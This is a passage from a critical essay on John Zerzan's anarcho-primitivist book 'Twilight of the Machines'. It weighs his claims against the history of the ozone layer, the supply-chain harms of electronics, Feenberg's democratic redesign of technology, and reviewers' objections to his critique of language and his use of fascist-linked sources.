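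"Breaking Point?" makes the broader claim that stress, depression and anxiety are highest where the technoculture is most developed. The international rankings of life satisfaction don't fit this well. Finland, one of the most digital countries, again comes first, and most of the other Nordic countries are close behind. Life satisfaction isn't the opposite of depression, but people would be unlikely to rate their lives so highly if advanced technology generally made them miserable.

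### The techno-fix and the cost of devices

In "Breaking Point?" Zerzan rejects the usual response to harm from technology, which is to improve the technology. He says every solution "only deepens the engulfing problems". He thinks governments have only more technology and more force left to fall back on. He also borrows Sahlins's idea that societies become less able to cope with challenges as they become more complex.

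Zerzan uses free software as an example of a remedy that doesn't address the underlying problem. Its licences let anyone read, change and share a program, which gives users some control over the code but none over how the computer was made or how the factory treated its workers. In 2009 a factory in Suzhou, China, that made touch screens for Apple had its workers clean them with n-hexane because it dries faster than alcohol. The solvent damages nerves, and 137 workers fell ill.

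The wider harms of computing have grown since Zerzan wrote. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about 70 percent of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries, and some of the miners are children who dig by hand. The United Nations estimated that people discarded 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022, of which less than a quarter was documented as collected and recycled. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to roughly double by 2030.

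So Zerzan is right that digital life pollutes and uses physical resources, but some of its harms can be reduced without giving up the technology. The Suzhou factory could stop using n-hexane and still make screens, and free software can reduce waste a little by keeping old computers useful after their manufacturers stop supporting them.

### The ozone layer

"Why Primitivism?" lists ozone holes among the signs of general crisis. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that it was thinning severely over Antarctica each spring. The main cause was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. At high altitude, sunlight breaks CFCs apart and frees chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

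Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase these gases out, and every country eventually joined. They have since eliminated about 99 percent of the production and use of the substances the treaty controls. The American agencies NASA and NOAA ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fifth smallest since 1992. It averaged about 18.7 million square kilometres at the height of the season, compared with 26.6 million in 2006, the largest on record. Weather affects the size of the hole from year to year, but the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica has also fallen by about a third since around 2000. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

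The remedy caused a new problem because manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of the most common HFC warms the planet roughly 1,500 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments therefore needed a further agreement, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which requires most countries to cut HFCs by 80 percent or more over the coming decades. Scientists expect it to prevent up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

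Zerzan could find much support in this history. CFCs were themselves a techno-fix, which chemists introduced around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. Some of the gases now replacing HFCs break down into trifluoroacetic acid, a chemical that persists in water. This looks like his chain of technologies, each making up for the last. CFCs were also unusually easy to replace, because a small number of companies made them and substitutes were available. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace.

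But the problems became smaller at each step. The main CFC in refrigerators warms the planet more than 10,000 times as much as carbon dioxide, so its replacement was far better for the climate as well as for the ozone layer. This refutes the claim that every solution deepens the problem. It also counts against Zerzan's statement that technological systems never retreat, since governments got rid of almost an entire class of industrial chemicals. And abandoning industry would do little to speed the ozone layer's recovery, because the CFCs already in the air last for decades, and those in old refrigerators and foam would leak out with nobody equipped to destroy them.

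### Redesigning technology

The ozone case fits better with the view of Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology who thinks people can redesign technology democratically. In *Alternative Modernity* (1995) he argues that technical designs reflect the interests of whoever had a say in them, so including other people can change the designs. One of his examples is Minitel, a French network of home terminals. The government intended it mainly for looking up information, but users turned it into a way to message one another. Another example is AIDS patients' campaign to change the rules of clinical trials, which had treated them as research subjects and given little weight to their need for treatment.

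In "The Modern Anti-World" Zerzan quotes one sentence of the book, in which Feenberg says technology is not a single value to choose for or against. He calls this "empty evasiveness" and says technicized civilization has nothing to fear from it. He doesn't discuss Feenberg's examples. His reply to the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who also wants to democratise industry, is more useful. Zerzan says Beck avoids the question of why this has never happened.

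It has happened, but only in parts of industry. American consumers began to avoid CFC spray cans in the mid-1970s, after scientists warned about them, and the United States banned most of them in 1978, years before scientists discovered the ozone hole. Still, Zerzan's question is a good one for Feenberg. Minitel's users changed what the terminals were for, but they had no say over the factories that built them, and the people who dig cobalt today have almost no influence on the design of a phone. Feenberg needs to explain how democratic control could extend that far down the supply chain. Zerzan would need to show that it can't, which doesn't follow from the fact that it mostly hasn't so far.

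### Zerzan on artificial intelligence

Zerzan has said very little about AI in his recent essays for *Fifth Estate*. *Where is Home?* (Zerzan, 2025) discusses information technology and the "algorithmic condition" of digitised society but does not name AI. *What is Society?* (Zerzan, 2026) mentions it once. Zerzan cites a 1998 estimate by Geoff Mulgan, a British professor, that a technology usually takes at least 50 to 60 years to spread through a society, and says that personal computers, smartphones and AI have halved this time. He makes no separate argument about AI and treats it as one more case of technology spreading faster while people regard it as inevitable.

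## How readers and critics received the book

Most reviews of *Twilight of the Machines* appeared in small radical magazines, and the reviewers already knew Zerzan's work well. Jason McQuinn had edited *Anarchy: A Journal of Desire Armed*, which published many of Zerzan's essays in the 1990s. *Fifth Estate* had published him from the mid-1970s until 1988, when he fell out with its editors over his theories. Josh (2008) reviewed the book in *John Zerzan Is Running on Emptiness* for the *Earth First! Journal*, a radical environmentalist magazine whose editorial collective he had just left. These reviewers mostly accept Zerzan's complaints about modern life but criticise his reasoning.

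The book attracted little notice elsewhere. A reviewer for the North Coast Journal, a weekly newspaper in northern California, valued its commitment as a polemic more than its editing or its readings of Nietzsche, Marx and Freud. Academics have mostly discussed Zerzan as a representative of anarcho-primitivism rather than reviewing this book. Lagarde uses him as an example in a philosophy master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Sunshine's (2013) sociology dissertation, *Post-1960 U.S. Anarchism and Social Theory*, devotes about twenty pages to him.

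The radical reviewers agree that the book repeats itself. Josh calls it redundant and misses the variety of Zerzan's earlier collections, which also covered labour history and classical music. McQuinn considers the repetition a small fault and thinks Zerzan's great strength is raising basic questions that other radicals avoid. The reviewers disagree about which essays are worth reading. Josh recommends the title essay and "Why Primitivism?", along with the essay on patriarchy, which he considers Zerzan's most substantial work on gender, but he compares "Overman and Unabomber" to a grade-school exercise. The *Fifth Estate* reviewer prefers the first half of the book and finds the second half mostly repetitive.

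Josh's most serious objection is to "The Iron Grip of Civilization", the longest essay in the book. In it Zerzan argues that the religions of the Axial Age, including Judaism and Buddhism, replaced direct experience of nature with promises of transcendence that helped maintain hierarchy. Josh replies that Zerzan relies on old sources that agree with him, and that these religions also contain anti-authoritarian and nature-loving strands. Josh seems to be right. The Hebrew Bible, for example, requires that servants and farm animals rest one day a week and that fields lie fallow every seventh year.

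Josh also suspects that Zerzan's call for "authentic spirituality" is subtly racist, because Jews and Buddhists would have to abandon their traditions to imitate foragers or white secular anarchists. This charge is hard to support because Zerzan rejects nearly every religion except animism, the belief that spirits inhabit the natural world. But Josh is right that Zerzan never explains how anyone would recover this spirituality.

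### Writing against language

The book opens with "Too Marvelous for Words", an attack on language. Zerzan had long been critical of language, suggesting in *Language* (1984) that it may be "the fundamental ideology" and that people may need to live without it.

McQuinn thinks Zerzan contradicts himself. He asks why Zerzan keeps writing, if all grammar is ideology, instead of using the direct communication he recommends. He also asks why everyone else can't use words to help free people if Zerzan can. The anthropologist Brian Morris makes the same objection in *Civilization And Its Discontents* (2024), comparing Zerzan to a lumberjack cutting the branch he sits on. Morris favours the libertarian socialism of Murray Bookchin, one of primitivism's main anarchist opponents.

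The objection that Zerzan uses the technology and language he criticizes is weak as a charge of hypocrisy. In VICE's *The Anarcho-Primitivist Who Wants Us All to Give Up Technology* (2014), he recalls a radio host telling him that he should live in a cave to be consistent. Zerzan replied that they couldn't have had the conversation if he did. Someone who wants fewer cars can reasonably drive to a meeting about it. Calling language harmful while using it isn't a logical contradiction either, because a harmful thing can be useful for a while. Near the end of the *Tractatus*, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein compares his propositions to a ladder that readers should throw away after climbing it, and Zerzan could say something similar.

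Besides suggesting hypocrisy, McQuinn's point raises a problem for Zerzan's argument about language. Zerzan makes many claims about how foragers lived and when farming began, and he expects readers to believe them. He must therefore think that sentences can describe the world accurately. If so, language doesn't always distort, and he needs to say which uses of it do harm. McQuinn himself thinks language alienates people when ideology turns it against them, much as the division of labour does when somebody forces it on them. He thinks people can also use language to expose ideology.

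Fifth Estate's *Some Words on The Word* (1984), a reply to Zerzan's original essay, objects that humans felt separate from nature as soon as they became self-aware, probably long before they spoke. The senses also come between people and the world, because they detect only what human organs can register. On this view, giving up words wouldn't restore unmediated contact with anything. Zerzan could rightly answer that seeing a tree is still more direct than reading about one, but words can also improve the seeing. Morris gives the example of watching a spotted redshank, a wading bird, and knowing from books that it nests in the Arctic tundra.

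The 1984 reply also describes language as growing within people rather than being imposed by society. Good evidence for this comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children who met at new schools from the late 1970s created a sign language that no adult had taught them. If children without a language invent one, it is hard to see how a free society could stay without language for long.

Zerzan is more cautious about his critique of language and symbolic culture in interviews than in his essays. He told VICE that his argument about language is the most speculative thing he has written, because nobody knows when speech began. In *Interview--John Zerzan*, from the late 1990s, he says only a rejection of symbolic culture goes deep enough, but adds that he may be wrong. When interviewers ask what could replace speech, he mentions Freud's guess that early humans were telepathic. There is no good evidence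 for telepathy, so he has not described a workable alternative.

### Spears without culture

Zerzan praises the makers of a 400,000-year-old spear for showing high intelligence without symbolic culture. The *Fifth Estate* reviewer asks how anyone could have passed on the knowledge of spear-making without culture, and whether a culture without symbols is possible.

It is possible, if culture means behaviour that animals learn from one another. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by spending years around adults who do it, and different groups use different techniques. But some skills are hard to learn this way. In 2015 Thomas Morgan and colleagues published an experiment in which people learned to make simple stone flakes. Learners who only watched did little better than those who worked from finished flakes, while those who received spoken instruction did best. Modern learners are used to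 speech, so the experiment doesn't show that early toolmakers had speech.

The possible age of speech is a bigger problem for Zerzan. He concedes that speech may be half a million years old. If it is, the people who made the spear may have talked, so the spear isn't clear evidence of intelligence without symbols.

The reviewer also finds it unclear which tools Zerzan would allow, and says that Zerzan seemed to reject toolmaking in earlier work. Zerzan's interviews give a fairly consistent answer. In *Interview--John Zerzan* he draws the line at the division of labour, and in *Anarcho-Primitivist Thinker and Activist John Zerzan* (2008) he accepts tools that need little or no specialisation. He told VICE that a good tool is one anybody can make. A digging stick passes this test and a phone doesn't, but many tools fall in between. Most adults in a band could learn to make a bow, for example,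 but some would make much better bows than others, and the band might soon come to rely on the best makers.

### Quotations and fascist sources

The *Fifth Estate* reviewer accuses Zerzan of collecting quotations that suit him and ignoring the arguments around them. The reviewer's main example is Adorno, who criticised modern society but denied that people could ever live in the unmediated unity that Zerzan wants.

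A passage in "Why Primitivism?" supports the accusation. Zerzan writes that Adorno "seemed to concur with elements of Spengler's thinking", and quotes a line about the utopia contained in the image of the West's decline. The line comes from the end of an essay in which Adorno credits Spengler with accurate predictions but attacks him for siding with power. Zerzan's sentence is literally true, but it omits that Adorno was criticising Spengler.

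The reviewer is more worried about fascism, while stating that Zerzan is "absolutely not a fascist" and has no sympathy for fascist politics. The reviewer also reports that Zerzan denounced a website that had asked to interview him, once its hidden fascist politics came to light. But fascists discuss his ideas online and have reviewed his books, and the reviewer finds it disturbing that he draws on writers with fascist connections. Spengler influenced the Nazis, though he later denounced them. The philosopher Martin Heidegger supported them, and the Romanian historian of religion Mircea Eliade supported his country's fascist Iron Guard.

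The reviewer also sees a philosophical resemblance between Zerzan's ideas and Nazism. Nazis blame Jews for abstraction and alienation, and want a racially pure community without internal divisions. They can therefore mistake Zerzan's attack on symbols and his ideal of an unmediated community for their own views. The reviewer asks him to confront fascist philosophy directly and explain why his ideas are incompatible with it.

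Zerzan's fascist readers are poor evidence against him, because writers can't choose who admires them. The reviewer also relies on Adorno's claim that the ideal of an unmediated self is intrinsically fascist, but that claim is too strong. Quakers, for example, seek direct experience of God, many of them without clergy, and they are best known for their pacifism. Zerzan can easily answer the political charge, since fascists want a powerful state, a leader, an army and a nation of millions, and he wants none of these.

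Zerzan thinks people have an authentic nature that civilization has corrupted, and fascists say similar things about their nations. To separate his view from theirs, he would have to say who belongs to a restored community and whether outsiders can join. He also accepts that a philosopher's politics can affect the philosophy. In a 1993 book review, he agreed with the author that Heidegger's Nazism was no accident. Readers can reasonably ask him to explain which of Heidegger's ideas he thinks are safe to use.

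In his dissertation, Sunshine traces Zerzan's ideas to unorthodox forms of Marxism and to the German right between the world wars. He argues that anarchists since the 1960s have mostly borrowed their theories from other traditions, and that some of those theories have foundations that conflict with anarchism.

Eliade was especially important to Zerzan. In Eugene Weekly's *Don't We Live in a Utopia* (2026), an article about his memoir, Zerzan describes discovering Eliade's work in a university library in 1981. Eliade wrote about a mythical age of creation before time existed. Zerzan wondered whether people had really lived like that, and turned to anthropology to find out. This step doesn't depend on Eliade's politics, but it does mean that Zerzan had a picture of a timeless original life before he knew the evidence for it. That fits the *Fifth Estate* reviewer's suspicion that Zerzan looks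 for quotations to decorate a finished argument, but doesn't prove it, because researchers often start with a hunch and then test it.

### Anthropologists or indigenous peoples

In *Have You Heard the News?*, Aragorn! (2009) objects to Zerzan's choice of one school of anthropology and asks why he depends on anthropologists at all. Some indigenous peoples survived colonisation with their ways of life partly intact. Aragorn! argues that if Zerzan thinks they have a better way of life, anarchists' first priority should be to get to know them and learn from those willing to teach. Instead, Zerzan recommends a way of life without relying on how the people who live it understand it.

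Aragorn! also disagrees with Zerzan about when the catastrophe happens. Zerzan warns that it is coming, but Aragorn! thinks it has already happened to most of humanity, through the genocide and forced assimilation that destroyed older societies and their memories, and that most people alive today are its survivors.

Zerzan does say people should look to indigenous wisdom, so the complaint is about how he learns from it. Aragorn! admits his own proposal has problems. He treats the white counterculture enthusiasts who sought out Native Americans in the 1960s and 1970s as a warning, because indigenous people have no duty to teach strangers and don't all want the same things.

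If Zerzan took the advice, he might also hear things that don't fit his theory. Many indigenous peoples of North America farmed long before Europeans arrived. Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) women grew most of the crops, and senior women chose the chiefs and could remove them. Their example, like the finds at Çatalhöyük, counts against a close link between farming and the domination of women.

### Later readers

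Readers have continued to find the book, mostly outside universities. *Review of "Twilight of the Machines" by John Zerzan* (2012), a blog post, admires its research but complains that it makes leaps in logic and proposes no way back to foraging. Fifth Estate's *This World We Must Leave* (2021), a review of a later collection, answers part of this complaint by saying that Zerzan doesn't advocate an immediate return to foraging and that critics who claim he does are attacking a straw man. But it also finds little in the later collection about what people should do.

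Morris is the harshest of the later critics. He has spent time with subsistence farmers and objects to the book's description of farm work as drudgery, saying it can be creative, sociable and pleasurable. He also rejects a sharp division between foraging and farming, since early farmers continued to hunt and gather. He concludes that anarcho-primitivism has become virtually defunct. He supports a rival kind of anarchism, which gives him some reason to favor that conclusion, and he offers no figures on how many people hold either view.

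Artificial intelligence has given at least one reader a new reason to take the book seriously. *John Zerzan, Twilight of the Machines* (2026), a blog review from Canada, describes reading it while worrying about climate change, technology billionaires and chatbots that had contributed to suicides and psychosis. With these worries in mind, the reviewer found it hard to disagree with Zerzan that civilization was a bad decision. The reviewer also took hope from students who were refusing some technologies.

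The reviewer is still "a long way from being aligned" with Zerzan's principles, and seems to value the book mainly for its anger and clarity. Students who refuse AI but stay at university are rejecting one technology and keeping the rest of industrial society. Zerzan would probably welcome the refusal but say it doesn't go far enough.

In his 2026 memoir, *Often in the Right Place*, Zerzan recalls that the anarchist writer Bob Black called him a religious thinker in search of the original sin, and he accepts that there is "some truth to that". *Fifth Estate* had made much the same criticism in its 1984 reply, which said he blamed language for humanity's Fall.

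The memoir also describes a talk in Turkey in 2004, where a sculptor asked why anyone would want a primitive life that sounded like mere survival. Zerzan's friends asked in return why anyone would want a life of working and watching television. The audience applauded this reply, but it is a weak answer because people can dislike both ways of living.

The Eugene Weekly article raises a more difficult objection, that many disabled people depend on technology to stay alive, but gives no direct answer from Zerzan. He does concede that many infants died in forager societies, and says he doesn't know whether a future society without civilization could avoid such deaths. He also admits he would be poorly equipped to live as a forager. For now he grows vegetables in his backyard, which he describes as practising domestication.
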